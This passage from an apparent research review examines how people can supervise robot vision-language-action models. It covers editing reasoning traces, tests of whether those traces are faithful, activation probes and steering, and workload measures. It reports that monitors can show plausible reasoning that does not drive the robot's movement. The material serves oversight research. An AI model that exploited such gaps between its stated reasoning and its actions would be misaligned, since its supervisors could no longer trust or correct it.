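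| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, which was small and came mostly from giving extra weight to the named feature. When the robot learned from the same demonstrations without that extra weight, the change was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation apparently helped more by identifying which part of each demonstration the robot should rely on than by producing better demonstrations.

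With the rollout, people had to diagnose the fault by comparing the movement with four objectives they had to remember, and they often picked the wrong feature. Several still liked having a concrete path to correct. With the explanation, they didn't have to diagnose the fault, but the wording was ambiguous. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others moved as far away as they could. The differences in workload were not significant.

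The result might be weaker at home, for two reasons. The explanation always named the right feature, so the experiment did not test what happens when the robot asks about the wrong one. People were also under no time pressure. They gave three demonstrations for each fault, and each took about 16 seconds. An owner has far less time than that while a robot is carrying a plate to the sink, so this kind of teaching has to wait until the robot has stopped.

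### When the robot learns its features as well

All the methods so far rely on features that a designer chose and a person can understand, such as height or tilt. When a feature is missing, the robot can learn it from feature traces. To record a trace, the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns to output a number that decreases along that path.

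The trouble is that dragging an arm away from a laptop can also change the arm's posture, its distance from the table's edge and the length of its path, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They tested this in a scene where a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. None of the networks they trained on arm movements learned that the laptop was the relevant object. All of them heavily penalized the area where the laptop and the cup had originally stood.

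Their remedy is to let the person edit the scene. The robot replays one fixed movement while the person moves objects until the movement becomes acceptable. Since the movement stays the same, the reason for the edit must involve the moved object. One of their networks, given each object's position relative to the gripper, learned a feature close to the correct one, while others learned to avoid too wide an area. People can also use edits to express preferences that no arm movement can show, such as keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop.

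Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would choose useful ones. To separate the laptop from the cup, a person has to think of the wrong explanations the robot might adopt and arrange a scene that rules them out. The person also needs a replay, which again means stopping first.

A learned feature is harder to supervise because its name may not match what the network computes. A person can check a weight on height by looking at the arm. But a feature that the owner taught as "distance to the phone" may measure distance to the left edge of the table, where the phone lay during the lesson. The intended and learned features produce the same movements until someone moves the phone. The arm may then carry a dripping plate over the phone while avoiding the spot where it used to be. If a correction raises the weight on "distance to the phone", the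 arm will avoid that empty spot even more strictly.

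## Reading and editing the robot's written reasoning

Some VLAs write a reasoning trace, which seems to make it easier for the supervisor to find and fix a wrong goal. If the kitchen robot writes "pick up the phone", the owner could change "phone" to "plate" and let the robot continue. This works only if the robot's movements depend on what it has written.

### How a robot writes first and moves second

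A reasoning VLA takes in the camera images and the instruction and writes the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It then computes the movement, with the finished trace as an extra input:

P(trace, movement | images, instruction) = P(trace | images, instruction) × P(movement | images, instruction, trace)

After each trace, DeepThinkVLA outputs ten steps of movement in a single pass. Each step consists of seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

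*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that the two halves are easier to learn than a direct route from images to movement. Pretraining has already taught the model a good deal about scenes and plans, so a fairly small set of examples is often enough to teach it to write traces. The trace then narrows a vague instruction to one definite step. Trinh and colleagues point out that designers of such models also present the trace as a tool for oversight, because a person can read it and correct the plan.

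However, the last term of the formula still contains the images and the instruction, so the formula doesn't force the policy to use the trace. A policy could learn to write good descriptions and still compute its movements almost entirely from the camera images.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained an early policy of this kind. It restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and chooses a rough direction such as "move left". It then writes down where the gripper and the objects are in the image before outputting a movement. This takes about 350 tokens per step, compared with seven for the same model without reasoning. To save time, the policy can keep parts of the reasoning fixed for several steps.

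The policy learned from traces that other models wrote for more than 2.5 million recorded steps. Detectors located the objects, and Google's Gemini wrote a plan that fitted the instruction and the recorded movement. The policy therefore learned to imitate plausible explanations written after the movements had happened.

Even so, the traces helped diagnose failures. When the arm was supposed to pick up a screwdriver, it reached for a hammer, which its trace had labelled as a screwdriver. A reader could tell that the arm had the wrong target and was not just reaching badly. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the policy could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that the two often matched.

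### People correct a robot in words

Zawalski and colleagues also let a person interrupt the arm once per attempt to comment on what it was doing, for example "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the comment, and the arm continued with the new trace, which the software kept fixed for five steps. On the hardest tasks, the arm succeeded in 32% of attempts without help and 80% with one correction. Two VLAs that do not write traces improved less when given the same kind of help through a revised instruction.

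A spoken correction can also bypass the trace. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an upper policy chooses a short verbal command every four seconds, and a lower policy turns the command into movement. To intervene, a person says "stop" and then gives a command, such as "move a bit to the left", which temporarily replaces the upper policy's choice.

Shi and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials per condition. Spoken corrections raised the success rate by 25 to 50 percentage points at the stages of packing a bag, by 30 to 45 in preparing trail mix and by 15 to 25 in cleaning a plate. The people giving corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, though they had operated the robot by hand to collect its training data. When Shi and colleagues retrained the upper policy on the corrections, the robot's success rate without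 any help rose by 15 to 45 points at each stage. The retraining data included the two seconds before each interruption, to allow for human reaction time.

The lower policy receives only one command at a time, so a correction doesn't conflict with an older instruction. But the policy can only carry out commands that resemble those in its training. Even when a person chose the commands, the robot was still far from perfect, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the lower policy.

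### A correct trace under a wrong instruction

Trinh and colleagues used DeepThinkVLA to test whether a robot follows its instruction or its trace when the two disagree. They ran ten simulated tasks in the same scene, so the robot couldn't tell from the images which task it was supposed to do. Software swapped object names in the instruction, the trace, both or neither, with 600 episodes in each condition.

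| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 59.3% |

When the robot had a wrong instruction, a correct trace raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The rate was still 38.0 points below the robot's undisturbed performance, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment. All ten tasks improved, but very unevenly. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, while success at putting a wine bottle on a rack rose from zero to 10.0%. Wrong text can also misdirect the robot, as the second row of the table shows.

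The correct traces came from the policy itself. At each rewrite, software gave the policy the right instruction and the current images, kept the trace it wrote and discarded the movement. The policy then computed a new movement from the wrong instruction and the saved trace. A supervisor wouldn't need to do this, because anyone who knows the right instruction can give it to the robot directly. The experiment is better understood as evidence that the text influences the movement.

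### Correcting the trace while the robot writes it

An oversight tool that works through the trace must meet two requirements, which Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) call correctability and actionability in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. Correctability is whether a monitor can detect and correct a wrong trace while the policy is still generating it. Actionability is whether the corrected trace changes the robot's movement in the intended direction.

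Their own tool, TRUST, is a second network that receives the images and the unfinished trace and estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct. It learned this from about 49,000 driving traces and 47,000 manipulation traces that a vision-language model had marked as right or wrong. When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the odds of the ten most likely next tokens:

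new weight = old probability × exp(β × (g − ḡ))

Here g is the network's score for the trace if that token comes next, ḡ is the average score of the ten candidates, and β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the kitchen robot's next word is "phone" with probability 0.7 and "plate" with probability 0.2, and "plate" scores 0.3 higher. With β = 10, the value used for manipulation, steering multiplies the odds of "plate" over "phone" by e³, or about 20, which makes "plate" almost six times as likely as "phone".

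Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model for driving from Nvidia, writes a one-sentence reasoning trace, such as "stop for the stop sign ahead", and then predicts a path. In a test of 730 traces, TRUST raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the wrong traces and made 5.6% of the correct ones wrong. A different judge model rated fewer traces as correct, but the improvement was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5% on 100 scenes.

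Karnik and colleagues then had the model drive through 888 simulated clips. On the 300 hardest, the collision rate fell from 15.3% (46 collisions) to 10.7% (32). Over all 888 clips it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. Judging from these rates, collisions on the 588 easier clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

The hard clips were those on which the car without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Clips chosen because of one bad run may well go better the next time by chance. But Karnik and colleagues also tested the same clips with a simpler method, in which the model writes four traces and uses the one the network rates highest. Collisions stayed at 15.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement with TRUST.

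The car's braking changed along with the text. On the hard clips, the number of statements about slowing down or stopping rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost after them nearly tripled. The car exceeded the recorded speed by 2.27 metres a second on average, down from 2.57.

TRUST adds about 81% to the model's computing time, and each step took roughly 2.3 seconds on an H100, a data-centre chip. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a car travelling at 17 miles per hour covers 17 metres in that time.

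**Manipulation.** TRUST also corrected much of DeepThinkVLA's text. Statements about whether the gripper was holding something went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, and statements about the next action went from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the robot did no better at its tasks, with a success rate of 78.9% before and 78.3% after over 1,509 simulated episodes. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

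To find out why, Karnik and colleagues compared the text with the movement of the gripper's fingers. Without TRUST, when the trace contained an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved accordingly during the next chunk in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the other 76.1%. With TRUST, they moved accordingly in 14.0% of cases.

The 9.0% probably understates how well the robot follows its reasoning trace, because the arm may need several chunks to reach a bowl before grasping it. This delay is a less convincing explanation for movement in the wrong direction. When the trace called for a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%.

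In another test, software replaced the entire trace in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% with its own traces, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace. These differences could all be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a correct trace helps.

### Why two studies of the same robot seem to disagree

Trinh and colleagues found that a correct trace let DeepThinkVLA complete many tasks it would otherwise have failed, while Karnik and colleagues found that correcting its traces made no difference to success. The results probably differ mainly because the instruction was wrong in the first experiment, so the trace was the only input that contained the right goal. In the tests of TRUST, the instruction was right, so the policy could take its goal from the instruction whatever the trace contained.

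That can't be the full explanation, because the robot also lost 20.8 points when its trace was wrong but its instruction was right. The choice of tasks matters too. Trinh and colleagues measured that loss on tasks where the robot could learn the goal only from language. On three other sets of tasks, where more of the goal is clear from the scene, the same swap lowered performance by between 3.2 and 6.2 points. Only 390 of the 1,509 episodes with TRUST came from the set of tasks where language matters most.

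The two studies also changed different kinds of words. The name swap changed the object of the task, which is close to changing the goal, while TRUST mainly corrected statements about the grip and the next action. DeepThinkVLA already identified objects correctly in 94.4% of cases, leaving few to correct, and TRUST did not improve that figure.

Some disagreement remains. In their 100-episode test, Karnik and colleagues falsified the objects named in the robot's written reasoning. The robot succeeded in 87% of episodes, no worse than with the text it wrote itself, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of a few percentage points.

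In the kitchen case, the arm reaches for the phone even though the instruction is correct. The rescue experiment doesn't cover this kind of error, and the results with TRUST give little reason for optimism. The 2024 experiment by Zawalski and colleagues is closer, because their arm also made mistakes under a correct instruction, and rewriting the trace often fixed them. But the person's comments gave the robot information it had lacked, such as where the screwdriver was, and the experiment used a different policy. Each policy may have to be tested separately to see whether editing its trace works.

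### Does the trace reflect the decision?

A trace can be useful without being a true account of how the robot chose its movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. They define faithfulness by what happens when an experimenter overwrites one step of the trace:

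p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a | last step)]

Here a is the movement, o is the images, and z′ₖ is the new text for step k. The policy writes any later steps itself, and E is the average over what it might write. If an experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful car turns right, whatever the images show. Taken literally, this standard is very strict, because a faithful kitchen arm could use a plate's position in the images to guide its movement only if it first wrote that position into the trace.

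Overwriting steps is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues instead check whether the description fits the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the movement fits the text. A faithful policy would pass all three checks, but so could an unfaithful one that computes its movement in some other way and writes text that happens to match.

AutoVLA, another driving model, seems to do something like this. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, looked at 202 scenes in which its trace announced a move to the left or right. In 187 of them the predicted path went that way. They then edited the traces and measured how far the path moved:

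effect = (shift after the edit) − (shift after a mere rewording)

Changing the decision in AutoVLA's written reasoning shifted its path by at most 0.20 metres on average, whereas deleting the reasoning shifted it by 0.45 metres. The presence of text evidently affected the path more than the text's meaning did. A supervisor who repeatedly saw the reasoning match the path would have good reason to trust it, but editing it would change the path very little.

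Alpamayo 1.5 has nearly the opposite problem. Editing its written decision shifted the path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, so the text has some influence. But when Manalu and colleagues left the text alone, the path ended on the announced side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, so someone who reads "nudge left" learns almost nothing about which way the car will go.

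These results are compatible with the fall in collisions under TRUST. Karnik and colleagues examined braking, and the model may follow its text more closely when setting its speed than its direction. Manalu and colleagues measured single predictions, but small shifts can add up over a whole drive.

Other tests of whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning traces affect its driving have had mixed results. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the traces with contradictory ones and saw no change in the path, but they tried this on only one scene. *VLADriveBench* (2026) is a framework for testing driving models by intervening on their traces. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), it showed that reasoning shapes the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION.

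### How well people judge a trace

People also judge written traces less reliably than the traces' readability suggests. Foutter and colleagues had four people check 100 driving traces for consistency. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators averaged 0.48 on whether the description fitted the scene. They reached 0.69 on whether the chosen manoeuvre followed from the reasons given, which they could judge from the text alone. A supervisor mostly has to make the harder comparison between text and scene, and to do so while the vehicle is moving.

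In an earlier step, an annotator compared the reasoning traces Alpamayo produced on 200 samples before and after a round of reinforcement learning. After that round, the model often predicted better paths even where its reasoning was no better, and sometimes where it was worse. Better paths are therefore weak evidence that the traces have become more trustworthy.

A trustworthy trace is especially hard to get in unusual situations, when a supervisor would most want one. Foutter and colleagues used an image model to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the hazard in both its text and its path, for matching reasons, in 4.6% of cases. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, but steered without slowing down. The edited images were unlike anything in its training, which may have lowered the figure.

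A policy that Foutter and colleagues trained to write consistent traces reached 7.6%, or about five scenes instead of three. On ordinary driving data, the same training made 61.4% of traces fully consistent, compared with 43.4% after training on path accuracy alone. This consistency can help a supervisor but can also mislead one, because consistent traces are more convincing and would be just as convincing if the policy ignored them.

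### Designs that leave more time for a correction

DeepThinkVLA replaces its trace faster than anyone can read it, but other designs are slower. In *ARC* (2026), a separate model writes traces in the background while the robot carries out one-second chunks of 15 actions. Each new chunk uses the latest trace that passed a format and length check. The robot never has to wait for a trace, but it may act on a description of a scene that has already changed. Here too, a person's edit would last only if the next trace kept it.

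In *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026), the policy writes a complete plan in words and predicted images before the robot moves. This takes about ten seconds, and an owner could use the pause to look for the phone in the plan. But the method assumes that the scene won't change. If someone moves the plate after the robot has made its plan, the plan may be out of date.

*RoboThink* (2026) leaves the reading to a software agent, which is too slow to control the robot itself but can work out what went wrong. If the robot has the wrong goal, the agent rewrites its instruction, and the robot undoes its motion before following the new one. If the robot has the right goal but moves clumsily, the agent sends hints such as "push right, slightly" through a separate channel. Rewriting the instruction makes sense because DeepThinkVLA's success rate fell far more with a wrong instruction than with a wrong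 reasoning trace.

### What people have actually done

Software made all the edits in the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, Karnik and colleagues, and Manalu and colleagues. In the study by Foutter and colleagues, people judged recorded traces but did not correct anything. Only in the two experiments from 2024 did people correct a robot during a task, and in both the person interrupted the robot before correcting it.

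Nobody had to edit a trace in either experiment. The participants in *Yell At Your Robot* gave the robot new commands, and Zawalski and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the trace. It is also unclear whether reading the trace helped people notice the error. One comment was "release the mushroom now!", which someone could think of just by watching the arm. Both experiments measured how often the robot completed its task, but not how long people took to notice a mistake or how often they stopped a robot that was doing well.

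None of these studies had a person read a trace as the robot wrote it, spot a wrong goal and change the text while the robot kept moving. A live test would also have to count unnecessary corrections, because a supervisor who stepped in at every false sentence would often interrupt a robot that was about to succeed. Without TRUST, about 31% of DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip were wrong, yet it completed 79% of its tasks.

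## Reading and steering the robot's internal activations

Most VLAs write no reasoning trace, so the supervisor has no text to read or correct. The goal lies somewhere in the internal activations, but there are too many to look through. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert, which has 18 layers and refines each action chunk in ten rounds. In each round, every layer holds 1,024 numbers for each of ten actions in the chunk, which adds up to about 1.8 million numbers every time the policy runs.

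### Probes and steering steps

A linear probe estimates a single fact from a weighted sum of activations:

estimate = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers find w and b by running the policy on many examples with known answers and choosing the values that bring the estimates closest to those answers. This does not change the policy.

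The same weights can be used to steer the robot. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compute the smallest change in the activations that moves the estimate to a target value:

x_new = x + (target − estimate) × w / ‖w‖²

Suppose the kitchen robot had only two activations, and researchers had trained a probe to give 0 when the arm ends up at the phone and 1 when it ends up at the plate. Its weights are (2, −1) and b is 0. If the activations are (0.3, 0.4), the estimate is 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which suggests the arm will end up at the phone. To raise the estimate to 0.7, the software adds 0.5 × (2, −1) / 5 = (0.2, −0.1). The new activations are (0.5, 0.3), and the estimate is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

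This arithmetic guarantees only that the probe's estimate changes. The arm turns towards the plate only if the later layers use the activations in roughly the same way as the probe.

### Labels from words and from sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers thought to label. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) instead took their labels from the vocabulary that a VLA inherits from its language model. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of many fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. Häon and colleagues projected each vector onto the vocabulary and listed the words that scored highest. For one vector in PaliGemma, the model on which π0 builds, these included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

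Interpretable vectors were about as common after robot training as before. The method needs no extra data, but the criterion for interpretability was loose. A vector qualified if four of its top 30 words followed a common pattern, so the other 26 could be unrelated to the label.

Single activations are also hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the few entries that are not:

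x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is the feature's strength at that moment. Researchers name a feature by looking at the situations in which it is strong.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs and found features for 79 motion, object and spatial concepts. Some of these features were general movement patterns with no clear meaning. Switching off a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information.

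A reconstruction can also capture most of the variation in a robot's activations but lose information the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over a whole chunk before encoding them, the autoencoder captured over 95% of their variation, but the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it ran on the rebuilt activations.

### Information that is present but does not decide the movement

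Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes on four vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5). The probes explained 81 to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, but much less of the variation in the movement the robot was about to make. Their accuracy on movements was about a third lower on real-robot data than on simulated data. The probes were therefore best at recovering the gripper's position, which a supervisor can already see. Some of the models also receive the arm's position as an input, which makes it easy to recover.

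A probe for the goal can have the same weakness. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, using the activations at the instruction's words. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. But when the researchers asked for a different object in a familiar scene, the robots mostly went for the old one. In simulation, four policies did so in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials. On a real robot, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and GR00T in 94.2%.

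In one simulated case, the instruction was for BBQ sauce, but the arm took the tomato sauce. A display built on these probes would have shown "BBQ sauce" throughout, repeating the supervisor's instruction without giving any evidence of what the arm was about to do.

Grant and colleagues report a similar gap. Their probes could tell with over 99% accuracy what kind of instruction a model had received, such as a correct or an empty one. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 simulated runs, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. They conclude that the model's grounding, the link between words and things in the scene, is intact and the failure lies later, in the action pathway. But telling kinds of instruction apart is much easier than locating the named object, so the 99% figure alone can't support that conclusion.

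Better evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who blocked parts of π0.5 to see which ones affected the arm. The instruction reaches the action expert by two routes. On one, the model first combines the words with the image, so it can link an object's name to where the object is. On the other, the action expert uses the instruction directly.

The researchers moved the requested object and ran the robot 200 times in simulation. The arm reached the object in 29 runs with both routes open (a stricter count than the 42 mentioned earlier), in none with the route through the image blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. The object's current position therefore influences the arm, but the direct route often overrides that influence and sends the arm to where the object stood in training.

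Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in familiar scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict. In π0, an earlier model from the same family, neither block helped the arm find the moved object. Where the fault lies therefore depends on the model.

Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% on a set of simulated tasks with moved objects. The method needs no extra training and no one to point out the object. It makes the robot follow its instruction more closely, but it doesn't let the supervisor choose a different goal.

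The size of a change in the activations is a poor guide to its importance. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from ten simulated tasks. They then copied activations between the original and altered runs of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to measure how each layer affected the predicted movement. They did not run the predicted movements on a simulated or physical robot.

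In GR00T, reversing a direction word, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on the prediction but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations. A display that highlighted large changes in activations could miss this reversal. A faster approximation of the method agreed closely with the exact measurement for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could show that the words affected the predictions but not that the models understood them.

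### Steering how the robot moves

Häon and colleagues steered robots by choosing vectors that promote words suggesting a concept such as "slow" and fixing the vectors' strength. They tested OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. The robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. Vectors associated with "up" also shifted the hand, mostly when the researchers changed the later layers or all layers.

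They then trained π0-FAST on demonstrations at varying heights and speeds and used it on a real UR5 arm. In ten runs per setting, steering toward "low" produced the lowest path for a toy penguin, but "high" differed little from no steering. "Slow" and "fast" showed the same pattern. In the speed test, however, the arm always carried out the unsteered movement while the software only calculated what the steered policy would have done.

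Speed and height are not goals. A slower arm still goes to the phone, although the owner gains some time. If the 27.7% difference applied to the kitchen arm's speed, switching from "fast" to "slow" would increase the available time from 5.5 seconds to about seven.

Labels such as "slow" can also mislead. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem. The same change in movement can have different consequences in different situations, so the right steering direction generally depends on the current state. For example, raising the hand lifts the plate only if the gripper is holding it. For the same reason, the owner can't predict where the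 phone will end up from a probe that recovers only its present position, because the outcome also depends on the movement the robot is about to make.

### Steering which object the robot chooses

Buurmeijer and colleagues came closer to changing a goal. They ran π0.5 on a real arm, 50 times per method for each task. In one task the arm had to pick up a mug of coffee, preferably by the handle, because gripping the rim put a finger in the drink. In the others it had to choose an object that was safe to put in a blender or an oven.

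| Desired choice | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, not rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic | 48% | 62% | 100% |

Steering added only about 1% to the computing time, so it would be fast enough for live use. The results show that a simple change in the activations can redirect a real arm to another object. But the unsteered arm chose each object about half the time, so steering did not have to overcome a strong preference. An arm that nearly always goes for the phone may be harder to redirect. The researchers fitted the probes on the 50 unsteered runs of the same task, with the two options fixed in advance. They did not test whether the arm went on to finish the blender or oven task.

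Grant and colleagues tried a blunter method, recording activations from the last two layers of the action expert during one task and pasting them in during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 then moved as it had in the recorded task. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller model. On a real UR10e arm, π0.5 switched tasks in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other.

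When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs. The last two layers come just before the output, so pasting in their recorded activations is close to replaying a recorded movement. In the kitchen, that would send the arm to wherever the plate stood during the recording. Changing the activations in the vision-language part looks more useful for correcting goals. In simulation, when the robot had no instruction, this restored the right goal on four of the five VLAs, while random edits of the same kind did not.

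**Steering towards success.** Lei and colleagues trained probes to tell successful runs from failing ones, using up to ten of each per task. They then steered π0.5 along the probes' weights. The average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2% over 15 simulated tasks with changed backgrounds or object positions, while steering in a random direction gave 44.0%. On a real robot, success rose from 12 to 22 of 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a circuit board, and from 6 to 16 of 50 at pulling out a USB connector. The method also raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a model of a different design, from 35.4% to 55.4% on eight simulated tasks.

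Some of these improvements corrected wrong goals. In one task, the arm often took butter when the instruction asked for alphabet soup, and steering raised success from 39.3% to 90.0%. But when the objects were in their usual places against a new background, the arm confused the soup with salad dressing instead, and steering it with the direction from the butter case lowered success from roughly 59% to 46%.

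The probe's label did not reliably show which way to steer either. Moving the activations in the direction the probe associated with failure helped in both real-robot tasks and in five of the 12 simulated tasks that improved. Lei and colleagues found which way to steer by trial and error, and they warn that a direction can predict an outcome without being a useful way to change it. A supervisor watching a failure score based on such a probe might see it rise while the robot was doing better.

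### What a supervisor could use

No one in these experiments used a probe or a steering control while supervising a robot. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes the nearest precedent, an interface that connects probes on OpenVLA to a simulator and to a screen with live camera images. At each step, the probes estimate how objects relate to one another and which subgoal the robot is pursuing. After the task, the user can scroll back through the images and estimates, which is useful for diagnosing a failure.

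For live supervision, a display would have to reduce the 1.8 million numbers to the object the arm is heading for and, once the arm is holding something, where it will put that object. The software could outline the target in the camera image and show the requested object next to it, so the owner sees "phone" beside "plate". A list of active features would take far longer to interpret, and the owner would still have to work out which of them affected the choice.

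A probe that reads the robot's goal has to be trained on labels taken from what the arm does. In ordinary successful runs, the arm picks up the requested object, so a probe trained on them may simply learn to repeat the instruction. Researchers would need to include many runs in which the arm goes to the wrong object, label each run by where the gripper first closes, and then test the probe on new objects, rooms and arrangements. Accuracy may be a problem even before those tests. When Grant and colleagues trained probes to identify π0.5's goal, accuracy reached 76.4% in the vision-language part and 62.6% in the action expert. Even at the higher rate, a display would show the wrong goal almost one time in four.

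A probe may not even work on another copy of the same model. When Zhang and colleagues asked π0.5 for a different object in an unchanged scene, the arm usually went to where that object had stood in training. In the similar test by Jiang and colleagues, it usually went for the scene's original target. Differences between fine-tuned versions of the model may explain the disagreement. If so, a manufacturer would have to check the display again after each update. The display also needs to show when the target is unknown, because a probe trained to choose between a plate and a cup will still output one of them when the arm is heading for a phone.

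A steering control needs preparation too. Lei and colleagues tried five steering strengths per task, with 20 runs each, before the final test. An owner can't do this while the arm is moving, so the manufacturer would have to prepare the steering directions beforehand and offer the owner a short list of objects. The manufacturer would also have to test that each choice redirects the arm, even when the object has moved. The owner could just say "the plate", so the control would be worth having only where it worked better than a new instruction, as it did with the coffee mug.

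Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that some choices may not be detectable early in a movement, and that steering can't undo a choice the robot has already carried out. In the kitchen, the arm's path is ambiguous for the first 1.5 seconds. A probe that identified the phone after half a second would give the owner one more second to act, but a probe that needed two seconds would identify it only after the owner could have seen where the arm was going.

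## Mental workload and the supervisor's attention

A display that correctly shows "phone" beside "plate" helps only if the owner looks at it in time. An owner who is cooking and watching a child may have no attention to spare, and one who has seen the arm clear the table for months without a mistake may have stopped looking. Useful oversight needs a workload between these extremes, but researchers have not established a numerical threshold for either.

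### How researchers measure workload

The most common measure is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a high rating means a poor one. In the original version they also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight w, and r is its rating:

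workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose the owner rates mental demand 70, time pressure 60, effort 50, performance 30, frustration 25 and physical demand 5, and chooses them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. The weighted workload is 55. Many researchers skip the weights and average the ratings, which gives 40. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) found a similar gap in real ratings from seven people, which averaged 65 with the weights and 52 without.

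*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the weighted and unweighted versions of the index. Some found the unweighted version more sensitive, some less and some equally so. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether either calculation is legitimate. If the step from 20 to 30 on a scale is not the same size as the step from 70 to 80, an average has no clear meaning. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, scores the index at 38% against guidelines for developing such scales in its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025).

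A bigger problem for supervision is that people usually fill in the questionnaire after the task, so it can't pinpoint a three-second lapse in attention. Hart adds that a previous task can affect the ratings, and that ratings do not always match performance.

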